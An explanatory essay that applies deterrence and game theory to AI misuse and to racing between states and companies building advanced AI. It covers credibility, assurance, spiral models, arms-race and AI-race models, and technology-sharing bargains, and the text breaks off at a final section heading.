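# Deterring AI misuse and rival racing when actors' beliefs and values are uncertain

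## Deterrence, assurance and what each side does not know

Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by making it expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. Much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists asked how to keep the Soviet Union from attacking the United States and its allies. Writers on AI have applied it to two other problems. A state or company may neglect safety as it races its rivals to build very powerful AI, and a person or group may use an existing AI system to do harm, for example to design a biological weapon. In both cases, neither the party trying to prevent the act (the deterrer) nor the party that might commit it (the challenger) can be sure what the other wants, believes or can do.

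This uncertainty is central to deterrence. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, concludes that the value of a deterrent step depends entirely on how the challenger perceives it. For example, a weapon deters a challenger only if the challenger knows it exists and believes someone might use it.

### Threats and promises

Deterrence by denial makes a challenger expect an attempt to fail. For example, an AI company can train its model to refuse questions about growing dangerous pathogens, so that a would-be attacker expects no useful answers. Deterrence by punishment makes a challenger expect a penalty even if the attempt succeeds. If a government threatens trade sanctions against any country that builds a forbidden AI system, even a working system might not be worth building. Most policies combine the two. Some of the classic theorists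 whom Mazarr and colleagues review thought denial more persuasive, because a challenger can see defences but has to guess whether the deterrer will carry out a punishment.

A red line is the act or threshold that triggers the deterrer's response, or that the deterrer wants the challenger to think will trigger it. One candidate for AI is fully automated research, in which thousands of AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a red line is usable only if the deterrer can communicate it clearly and detect a crossing, and the challenger cannot reach the unwanted act without crossing it. A national border meets these conditions fairly well, but automated research meets them poorly because the help AI gives to AI researchers grows smoothly, and a challenger can advance in steps so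 small that none of them seems to justify a response.

A threat or promise is credible if the other side expects its maker to carry it out. For a threat, the other side must believe that the maker is both able and willing to act. If a state threatens to disable a rival's data centre with a cyberattack, the rival will ask whether the attack would work and whether the state would really launch it, given how the rival could retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the second question with a scene from a Joseph Conrad novel in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the scene, a frail chemist carries a bomb in his jacket and keeps a hand on the trigger. The bomb protects him from the London police only because they believe he would set it off.

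Deterrence also requires an assurance, which people tend to forget: a promise that a challenger who holds back will not be attacked or exploited for it. Schelling observes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands that he will be safe if he stops, since otherwise he gains nothing by stopping. In a podcast episode presented by CWP (2023), a Columbia University programme on China, Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen apply the point to Taiwan, arguing that the threat of punishment has to be conditional as well as credible. Assurance is unusually important with AI because a state that stops its own project may be giving up its best protection against a rival that continues. If it expects the rival to finish first and dominate it anyway, a threat against its own project gives it little reason to stop and some reason to hurry.

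Schelling reserved the word "deterrence" for preventing an act that has not begun. He called making someone stop or undo an act "compellence", and thought it harder because the demand needs a deadline and raises awkward questions about how far the other side must go. Several American companies say they are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Demanding that they halt today would therefore be partly compellence, while demanding that nobody take some later, clearly marked step would be closer to deterrence.

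### Rivals and misusers

The challengers in a race are the few states and companies able to build the most advanced systems. They need specialised chips and large data centres, which outsiders may be able to observe. They also have much to lose, such as trade, territory, reputation or, for a company, the business itself. A deterrer can identify them, study them and tailor its threats to them.

Governments do not always distinguish foreign companies from the states they are based in. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated this private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power. If a foreign government believes that every American laboratory works for the US government, a company's product plans can look like national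 strategy, whatever its actual relations with the state.

Unlike racing, misuse can come from anyone with access to a capable model, though nearly all of these people are harmless. The deterrer usually does not know who the dangerous ones are until they act, and may not know even then. Attackers who stay anonymous have little to fear from punishment. Some attackers have no territory or business to threaten, and a few are willing to die. Scholars of terrorism faced these problems long before AI. The research firm NSI (2024) describes how they adapted deterrence theory to violent groups and developed variants such as deterrence by delegitimization, which relies more on undermining the justification for violence than on making violence riskier or harder.

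A company that runs a model on its own servers can deter misuse by denial, because it can refuse, monitor or cut off access. Denial is much harder once anyone can download the model and run it at home. An actor trying to deter a rival doesn't control the rival's model, so it would have to interfere with the rival's facilities or rely on punishment.

### What each side does not know

In game theory, a situation has incomplete information when at least one party does not know another's values, beliefs or capabilities. A deterrer who judges two of these correctly may still fail by misjudging the third. People often group all three as "uncertainty about the adversary", which can hide which one the deterrer has wrong.

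Whether a threat deters depends partly on what its target values. According to Mazarr and colleagues, Soviet leaders considering an invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 were driven mainly by fear of letting a client state slip out of the communist orbit, and that fear led them to play down the risks. A threat designed to outweigh the gains of conquest would not have addressed that fear. The same study finds that desperation drives aggression more often than opportunism does, and that some frightened states are close to impossible to deter. By analogy, a government that wants advanced AI for prestige and economic growth might give way to sanctions that would not move a government convinced that it faces ruin without the technology. The US think tank NIPP (2025) therefore calls for deterrence "tailored" to each opponent's goals, view of risk and way of making decisions. This is sensible advice,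 but following it requires knowledge that is hard to get. Treating a state as a single actor is also a simplification, because one leader may accept a gamble that the next would refuse.

Beliefs matter separately from values. Two governments with identical values will behave differently if one thinks very powerful AI would escape human control and the other thinks the danger is exaggerated. The government that expects to lose control hardly needs deterring. A challenger that thinks it is about to lose the race may also act differently from one that thinks it is comfortably ahead. Its beliefs about the deterrer's intentions matter too. Patell and Guest list three things America's adversaries may be unsure of: whether AI could give anyone overwhelming power, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would want to use it against their survival. Doubt about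 any of these makes reassurance easier, because the adversary starts out less alarmed.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is hard to count the way one counts planes or missiles, and that existing measures of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two states could go to war, each expecting a good chance of winning, when one of them might already have lost control of important computers to a cyberattack it had not detected.

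Some of what each side does not know is private information held by its rival. A government knows roughly how large its own AI programme is, for example, and could tell its rival if the rival would believe it. Other information is unknown to both sides, so they could not learn it from each other even if they were completely honest. MIRI points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding flaws in software, and that refinements can add abilities to a model after its main training is over.

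Game theorists model private information by giving each player a type, meaning its hidden characteristics, such as whether it would dominate others if it could. In a Bayesian game, each player knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the other's. It then chooses the action that serves it best on average, given those probabilities and what it expects each type of opponent to do.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. Two states can each race to build powerful AI or hold back. A dominating type always races. A content type wants only to be safe. For a content state, racing costs 20 points in money and accident risk, whatever the other does. Holding back costs nothing if the other state holds back too, and 100 points if the other races. Let *q* be the probability that each state assigns to the other's being the dominating type, and suppose that each expects a content rival to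 hold back. Then:

- the expected cost of holding back is 100 × *q*;
- the cost of racing is 20;
- a content state therefore holds back only if *q* is below 0.2.

Two content states will both race if each sees a one-in-four chance that the other is not content. Below 0.2, restraint is possible but not certain, because both will still race if each expects the other to. Even a state that is quite sure of its rival's good intentions will race if it thinks the rival is suspicious enough of it to race. A credible threat that raises what a state loses by racing from 20 to 40 moves the tipping point from 0.2 to 0.4, while a credible assurance lowers the suspicion, *q*.

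### Superintelligence and the decisive advantage

The loss of 100 points represents a fear about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems took over the work of improving AI systems, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. The transition could also be slow, and sceptics doubt that the loop would produce runaway improvement at all.

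Strategists worry that whoever wins the AI race might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A smaller lead would still be alarming. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", in which one state has the others at its mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state might have, for example, a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure but could not neutralize that country's nuclear weapons.

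Whether a decisive advantage is possible is disputed, and the main question is whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten a counterstrike. A technology that spread gradually through the economy, as the inventions of the Industrial Revolution did, would not necessarily give the leader such an advantage. Those who take the possibility seriously imagine AI that locates every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or that makes a leakproof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon, as reported by Rendall and colleagues, replies that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it could matter much. Patell and Guest also think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is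 attainable, since the attacker would have to push the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. That standard would be hard to meet, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

The belief can do damage even if it is false. A government that expects a rival to gain unanswerable power may race in turn and cut corners on safety. It may also consider a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming too strong later. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. No safe experiment could settle in advance whether the belief is true. The main proposals for avoiding such a war therefore try to change what the other side expects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction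 (MAIM). Patell and Guest examine restraint, a strategy in which the United States would show that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten other states' survival. It would do this partly through costly signals, which are acts that a state with other intentions would lose too much by copying.

### Why direct evidence is thin

As far as anyone knows, no threat has yet stopped a state from building superintelligence, so there is no record of successes and failures to study. The military record is much longer but still hard to interpret. Mazarr and colleagues explain that when no attack comes, the deterrer's threat may have worked, something the deterrer never learns of may have prevented the attack, or nobody may have intended to attack; early deterrence theorists nevertheless made confident claims with little evidence. The RAND team could assemble only 39 cases of American efforts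 since 1945 to deter attacks on other countries, and those cases differ in many ways. AI researchers therefore have to draw on several partial sources. Mathematical models show what follows from assumed motives but cannot establish that real leaders have them. Experiments and simulated crises put people, and sometimes AI systems, in the challenger's position, but with stakes far below the real ones. Official documents and surveys give some evidence of what governments and publics believe, although a government may have reasons to misstate its beliefs. Researchers can observe more in the conduct of AI companies that have made safety promises, in technical tests of whether one party could check another's compliance, and in the misuse of models already on the market.

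## General theory: the calculation made by the party being deterred

A challenger deciding whether to defy a threat compares the outcomes it expects from defying it and from holding back. Writing this comparison as simple algebra shows what a deterrer has to get right.

### The condition for deterrence

Take a government that is thinking of starting a forbidden AI project. Let *V* be the value of the finished project if nobody interferes with it. The government believes that the deterrer will act with probability *p*, and that this action, if it comes, would stop the project with probability *q*. It therefore expects to keep the prize with probability 1 − *pq*. If the deterrer acts, the government also pays an added cost *K*, for example in lost trade, whether or not the project survives. Going ahead is then worth (1 − *pq*)*V* − *pK* on average. Holding back is worth *S*, which is negative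 if the government expects to suffer for its restraint. It proceeds if

(1 − *pq*)*V* − *pK* > *S*.

Solving for *p* shows that the threat works only if *p*, the belief the deterrer has to create, is above (*V* − *S*) / (*qV* + *K*). Denial raises *q*, punishment raises *K* and assurance raises *S*. When culprits can hide, as those who misuse AI often can, *p* also has to include the chance that the deterrer identifies the right one.

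The following numbers are invented for illustration. In every row *q* is 0.7 and *K* is 60.

| Case | *V* | *S* | Belief (*p*) needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 0 | above 0.77 |
| Bigger prize | 300 | 0 | none is enough |
| Challenger expects to be exploited if it complies | 100 | −40 | none is enough |
| Challenger expects to gain from complying | 100 | 40 | above 0.46 |

In the basic case, suppose there is a 90% chance that the deterrer would act, but the challenger believes the chance is only 50%. The challenger goes ahead because it expects to gain 35 points. Had it known the true probability, it would have expected to lose 17 points and would not have gone ahead. Its decision depends on its estimate of the deterrer's resolve rather than the deterrer's actual resolve, so a sincere threat that the challenger only half believes can leave both sides worse off than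 if there had been no dispute.

With a prize of 300, the challenger still expects to gain 30 points when it is certain that the deterrer will act. To deter it, the deterrer would have to make its action more than 80 per cent likely to succeed, or raise the added cost above 90. A bid for superintelligence could be hard to deter because a government might think the prize enormous. But MIRI notes that states are often averse to risk. The expected gain of 30 comes from a 70 per cent chance of losing 60 and a 30 per cent chance of gaining 240, and a cautious leadership might refuse that gamble. MIRI adds that fear or ambition could push leaders into risks they would normally avoid, so the deterrer cannot count on their caution.

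People tend to overlook the case in the third row, where the prize is back to its original size and the challenger is certain that the deterrer will act. The challenger expects −30 if it proceeds and −40 if it complies, so it proceeds. Making the threat more believable cannot help, but a harsher punishment might. So might a believable promise that the challenger will not suffer for holding back, which would return *S* to zero and the threshold to 0.77. This promise is the assurance that Schelling insisted a threat needs. If compliance also brought benefits worth 40 points, perhaps through a share in the technology, even a half-believed threat would be enough.

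Threats and assurances can also work against each other. A military build-up that makes a punishment more believable may also convince the challenger that complying would leave it at the deterrer's mercy. The build-up then raises *p* but lowers *S*, so it could either strengthen or weaken deterrence.

All five quantities are the challenger's estimates. Michael Mazarr's review of RAND's research, *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), therefore advises deterrers to start with the potential aggressor's interests and motives, and to both threaten harm and make the alternatives to aggression more attractive.

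### How deterrers misread the other side

There are historical examples of mistakes about nearly every term in this calculation, and many of the best-known come from the political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Deterrence and Perception* (1982–83) defined expected punishment in terms of the cost and probability that the challenger perceives, and then showed how often governments had misjudged their opponents' perceptions.

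Theodore Roosevelt got the sign of *K* wrong. During fighting in Cuba early in the twentieth century, he threatened to send in troops if anyone raided American property. Both Cuban factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. Japan's leaders made a different error about *K* in 1941. They assumed that attacking Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States, but many expected the war to stay limited and end in a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. American threats to North Vietnam in the 1960s failed because of *V*. Officials in Washington worked hard to make the threats credible, but the North valued reunification enough to fight the threatened war.

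Mistakes about *S* may be the hardest for a deterrer to notice. Jervis observed that challengers often feel they will suffer grave losses unless they act, while deterrers usually imagine them to be tempted by gain. In the autumn of 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea, China feared that the United States would threaten it next. American leaders had no such intention and thought everyone knew this, so they failed to see how hard China would be to deter, and China entered the war. An American government that regards its own AI programme as obviously defensive could make the same mistake.

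Jervis thought that errors about *p* probably cause more failures than errors about values, although he conceded that scholars knew remarkably little about how credibility works. They did not know, for example, whether a reputation for firmness belongs to a leader, a government or a country, or whether backing down over one issue makes others expect a retreat over another. Jervis compared the problem to poker, where players who have just caught someone bluffing may call him next time because he seems to bluff a lot, or fold because they think he won't dare to do it again. Similarly, a state that lets a rival cross one red line cannot be sure whether the rival will expect it to back down again or stand firm next time.

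Misperception can also deter when the deterrer has done very little. In the 1930s British officials overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25, and wrongly believed that Germany had built its air force mainly to destroy cities. Hitler encouraged the fear, but Jervis attributed most of it to British politics. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the idea that bombing wins wars. Supporters of appeasement could use the estimates to argue that war would be ruinous, and their opponents could use them to demand more aircraft. Similarly, a state might abandon an AI project because it feared a sabotage capability that its rival did not have, and the rival would probably credit its own policy for the decision.

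The algebra treats the terms as independent, but in practice they may not be. Japan's leaders found the American demands intolerable, and Jervis suggested that this may have helped persuade them that the war would be short, since the alternative was to give up something they could not bear to lose. On this account, a very low *S* lowered their estimate of *K*. If desperate leaders think this way, more threats may achieve little, because the leaders have a motive to ignore them.

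Jervis argued that governments should leave a wide margin for error, because experiments show that people are overconfident. When people gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer, only about 75 per cent of the ranges did. If deterrence needs a belief of 0.77, a deterrer should not aim for 0.8. Jervis also thought that the other side's expectations often obscure subtle signals. An American official proposed such a signal in 1965, when he suggested sending an airborne brigade to Vietnam instead of Marines, because the Marines' heavy equipment would imply that they meant to stay.

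American planners did not always try to find out what the Soviet Union expected to happen if it complied. According to *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009), they often worked out what it could do, assumed the worst, and inferred its intentions from that. This method can help planners estimate an opponent's strength, but not what it fears about complying.

### How a small doubt can cause an arms race

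The usual advice is to be tough with a greedy challenger, but toughness may make things worse if the challenger is frightened. Jervis called the second pattern a spiral, in which a state arms to defend itself, its neighbour cannot tell these weapons from offensive ones and arms in turn, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Schelling had described a similar problem in 1960 with a story about a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

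Jervis believed that the spiral arises partly because leaders do not understand it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that it can arise even when leaders understand it perfectly. In the paper's model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both score zero. A state that builds incurs a cost, *c*, which only it knows, and gains a small amount, *μ*, if the other does not build. A state that does not build while the other does suffers a large loss, *d*. Each state's cost is its type. If *c* is below *μ*, the state builds whatever it expects the other to do. If *c* is higher, the state would prefer that neither built, but would build if it were sure that the other was building.

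To illustrate the mechanism, again with invented numbers, suppose *d* is 100, *μ* is 1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 80.

1. Only states with a cost below 1 are bound to build. They make up 1.25 per cent of the possible types.
2. A state that sees a 1.25 per cent chance of facing one of these also sees a small chance of losing 100 points. If its own cost is below about 2.2, building is now the better choice. That brings the share of types that build to 2.8 per cent.
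3. The danger has now grown, so states with a cost of up to 3.8 build too, and the share reaches 4.7 per cent.
4. The share passes 10 per cent at the fifth round and 39 per cent at the tenth. By the fifteenth every type builds, including those for which building costs 80.

These rounds take place entirely in the leaders' heads, as each works out what the other must be thinking. They are certain to end in an arms race, even though both sides almost surely wanted to avoid one. In the earlier example of dominating and content states, a content state could relax if the chance of facing a dominating rival was below one in five. That was possible because the example had only two types. Here there is always another type slightly more nervous than the last, so fear can spread from one type to the next.

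Whether it does so depends on how common the nervous types are. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every cost *c*, the probability of facing a state with a cost of *c* or less, multiplied by *d*, must be at least *c*. Evenly spread costs satisfy it. But suppose 19 out of 20 possible types have costs above 60. Even if all the other types armed, each of these high-cost states would face only a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100 points. That expected loss of 5 points is less than the cost of arming, so the chain breaks. Everyone might still arm if everyone expected it, but nobody would have to. Distrust must also be mutual, because the chain could not start if both sides knew the true cost of even one of them.

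### When talk helps

Talks between these states would seem pointless, since each wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever its own plans, and will say whatever achieves that. In the model, the arms race would still be certain if tough states were supposed to announce themselves as hawks and peaceful ones as doves.

Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious arrangement that works. The toughest states and the peaceful majority both call themselves doves. States in between, which are fairly willing to arm but would refrain if they were sure the other side would too, call themselves hawks. If both sides call themselves hawks, neither arms. If one calls itself a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. If both call themselves doves, the peaceful states refrain and the toughest ones secretly arm.

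In-between states are willing to send a hawkish message, even though it makes an arms race more likely, because they care most about avoiding a mismatch and the message removes any doubt about what the other side will do. Their honesty helps everyone else, because a peaceful state that receives a dovish message then knows it faces either another peaceful state or one of the rare aggressors, and not a nervous in-between state through which fear would have spread. When aggressors are rare enough and the gain from arming alone is small enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

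In this model, talk can prevent the race only if trusting states risk being cheated, and occasionally they are. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet while intending to break his word. They count Ronald Reagan among the hawks because he called the Soviet Union an evil empire before he concluded successful arms control talks with it. They chose both examples to fit the model, so neither is a test of it.

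If being the only armed state brings a very large gain, building weapons is the best choice for most types of state whatever the other side does, so reassuring messages don't change their decisions. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage may see itself in this position, while one that expects a modest lead would have more reason to negotiate. Models of AI races also include the risk that the winner's own system causes a catastrophe.

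### When weapons make peace harder to keep

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, working paper 2008, journal article 2010) showed that whether a more painful war is easier to deter depends on what the two sides know. In its model, two armed groups choose in each period between peace and a surprise attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever it is worth more than a successful surprise attack. More weapons then always help, because they make even a successful attack more destructive for the attacker.

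Now suppose each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A leader who thinks peace worthwhile must consider that the rival's estimate may be lower, and that the rival may have the same worry about the leader's. Each side then also has a reason to attack to avoid being caught unprepared. Even if the errors are tiny, peace between equally armed sides survives only if it is worth more than the payoff from attacking first plus the loss a side avoids by fighting at once instead of waiting to be attacked.

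In the following invented example, lasting peace is worth 100 to each side.

| | Few weapons | More weapons | Overwhelming weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack first | 70 | 65 | −500 |
| Both attack at once | 20 | 15 | −505 |
| Be caught unprepared | 0 | −40 | −510 |
| Saved by not being caught unprepared | 20 | 55 | 5 |
| Total that peace must exceed | 90 | 120 | −495 |

Chassang and Padró i Miquel argued that peace holds when weapons are few, fails when there are somewhat more, and returns when they are overwhelming. Adding some weapons makes every kind of war worse, including a successful surprise attack, but peace fails because being caught unprepared becomes so much worse than fighting at once. With overwhelming weapons, neither side gains by going first. They offered this as a reason why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the Cold War from turning into open war while semi-automatic rifles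 fuelled civil wars in Africa, though they did not test it against rival explanations. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, reached a similar result with a bargaining model, in which raising the losses from conflict does not steadily lower its probability. When those losses are small and striking first brings a large advantage, each side becomes readier to fight the more it expects the other to. In other conditions, expecting a fight makes each side hold back.

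Unequal strength can also help keep the peace in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. But the weaker side must keep enough force to make attacking it unattractive. In separate work on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that when both sides know what is at stake, peace may be harder to sustain if a strong country alone acquires such weapons, because the other can no longer retaliate effectively. Similarly, a large lead in AI might reduce the leader's fear of a surprise attack, but a lead that cancelled the other side's nuclear deterrent could remove the leader's reason not to attack.

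### What the models cannot say about a real rival

These results explain how peace could fail among sensible people, but not how likely it is to fail between any two particular governments. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the outcome depends on how costs are distributed across the possible types, which both players know from the start. An analyst studying two or three governments with advanced AI programmes has no large population of similar governments from which to estimate that distribution. Small changes in the assumed distribution can turn a certain arms race into an avoidable one, so a confident forecast from such a model would mostly reflect its author's assumptions.

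The models also cannot show whether a rival is greedy or afraid. Baliga and Sjöström assumed that mutual distrust causes the trouble, and said they therefore could not contribute to the Cold War argument over whether to reassure the Soviet Union or face it down. Answering that question requires evidence about the rival itself, and Jervis's cases suggest that governments read such evidence badly. Baliga and Sjöström also noted that treating each country as a single player leaves out extremists, who may want negotiations to fail and might riot to frighten the other side's leader into arming. An AI company that profits from a race could similarly benefit from its government's fears.

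Most of this theory also assumes that each party knows who else is involved. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a preprint, examined sixteen treatments of the choice between striking another party, cooperating with it and leaving it alone, and found that ten of them fixed the set of parties in advance. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has found a neighbour that is certain to attack it. If no one else is involved, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 of three periods if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish the agent for striking or help it if it holds back. If the agent believes the chance that such a party will act is above about 0.45, the case for striking depends on what it believes that party would do. The example is far more abstract than a contest between governments, but an attack on one AI project could likewise draw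 in a developer whose progress the attacker had not noticed.

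## Models of AI races between rivals with private information

In the arms-race models of the previous section, states harm each other by arming or attacking. Models of AI races add a danger that comes from the technology itself. Each competitor divides its effort between making its system safe and finishing first, and an unsafe winner harms everyone, including itself. A competitor that wants to be careful has to judge how much it can slow down without falling too far behind, and that judgment depends on what it believes about its rivals.

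Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman introduced this set-up in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Emery, Park and Trager explain in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that each team's score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that when the teams are hostile enough, disaster becomes more likely as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues objected that this finding depends on two extreme assumptions: that the tiniest lead guarantees victory, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

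### When knowing more about a rival makes the race safer

The same researchers later published a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If the rival wins safely, the state scores 1 − *η*, where *η* stands for enmity. When *η* is 1, a state regards its rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

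The better performer is more likely to win but can still lose. A state whose performance (its capability minus its spending on safety) is ahead of its rival's by *k* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)). Emery-Xu and colleagues call *m* the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 73 per cent chance if *m* is 10 and a 99 per cent chance if *m* is 50. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, as it does when nobody knows which line of research will work. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it had started to hide its results and accept more risk. In the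 model, too, races generally become more dangerous as decisiveness rises, because each cut in safety spending then does more to raise a state's chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are unknown (a state cannot judge even its own), private (each state knows its own but not its rival's), or public. When capabilities are private, weak states cut the most corners on safety because they suspect they are behind, while strong states can be careful. When capabilities are public, how much states cut corners depends on the gap between their capabilities.

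The effect of the gap is clearest when the better performer is certain to win. Suppose *η* is 0.9, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1. The laggard will cut its own safety to win, but only until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens when its safety level is a tenth of the leader's. To stay ahead of a rival willing to cut that far, the leader can set its safety level no higher than the gap divided by 0.9, with the gap measured in units of capability such that full safety uses up one unit.

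| Capability gap | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

Revealing capabilities therefore lets rivals who are far apart relax, but leads rivals who are close to cut safety drastically. Decisiveness determines which effect is larger on average. In a simulation with *η* at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was below. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. As luck becomes more important, rivals who know they are close gain less from each cut and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, and the weaker ones go on taking risks.

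Disaster is least likely when states do not know even their own capability. With the values from that simulation, but with the better performer certain to win, the paper's formulas give a 20 per cent chance of disaster when capabilities are unknown and about 50 per cent when each state knows its own. A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind never learns that it is weak enough to need to gamble. No policy could create this situation, though, because real developers have some idea of how capable they are.

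Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give way. American leaders did think they were behind, but they could not check the claim and responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a real demonstration by a close competitor, and it set off the space race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and the main danger in the missile race was a build-up of weapons rather than an accident during development. The cases are better evidence that exaggerating a lead can fail to deter a rival than that the model correctly predicts how often it will fail.

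An AI developer deciding whether to reveal its progress would face the same problem. Announcing a large lead might persuade a rival to slow down, and announcing a small one might make it rush, but the developer may not know how large its lead is until the rival responds. The model cannot predict whether the developer would announce its lead, because the states in the model have no control over what they reveal.

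The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a loser's tests can also go wrong, the race is more dangerous in all three situations, because each state benefits less from its own caution and so is less cautious. The loser is also likely to be the weaker state, which tends to be less careful.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader might also make it worthwhile for a laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models such a bargain. Two states do research over many periods towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings a lasting gain to the state that reaches it first and a lasting loss to the other. Neither knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. The smaller discoveries along the way are useful, but research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states.

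Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gains because it gets technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents. In the previous section's calculation, sharing raises *S*, the value to the challenger of holding back.

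Whether both sides will keep the deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides keep the deal. At three or more, the leader prefers to race because it is no longer worried enough about the laggard to make a deal worthwhile. The gaps at which the deal holds vary with the other values in the model, and if small discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without any deal. High stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing the race in their example from 4 to 1, no deal was possible at any gap, because the leader had too little to fear from a race.

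The leader can also pay the laggard in cash to stay out of the race, but this fails in some cases where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that does no research and receives no technology falls further behind each year, and eventually it could not rejoin the race even if the payments stopped. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin while it still can, and a leader that foresees the laggard's return will stop paying even earlier, so the two never reach a deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard always remains close enough to threaten a race.

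Stafford and Trager also tested whether the bargain needs verification. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would reveal it. The laggard may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are likely and damaging, since it receives the leader's discoveries anyway. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the deal requires it to share something on a fixed schedule. This deal can also hold for some parameter values, but it can collapse if the leader happens to have nothing new to share when a transfer is due. In each version only one side is unable to check the other, so Stafford and Trager did not show that a deal would hold if neither side could.

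Their historical parallel is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to help them with civilian nuclear technology. Several countries close to being able to build a bomb insisted on that promise. Historians disagree about whether this exchange was the treaty's central bargain, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. Sharing AI discoveries could similarly help a laggard that later decided to race.

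The bargain also does not address the laggard's worst fear, which is what happens after the leader reaches transformative AI. The model ends at that point, with the laggard bearing a fixed loss. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would want some assurance about what happened afterwards. Without that assurance, it might do something the model leaves out, such as attack the leader's project.

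### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

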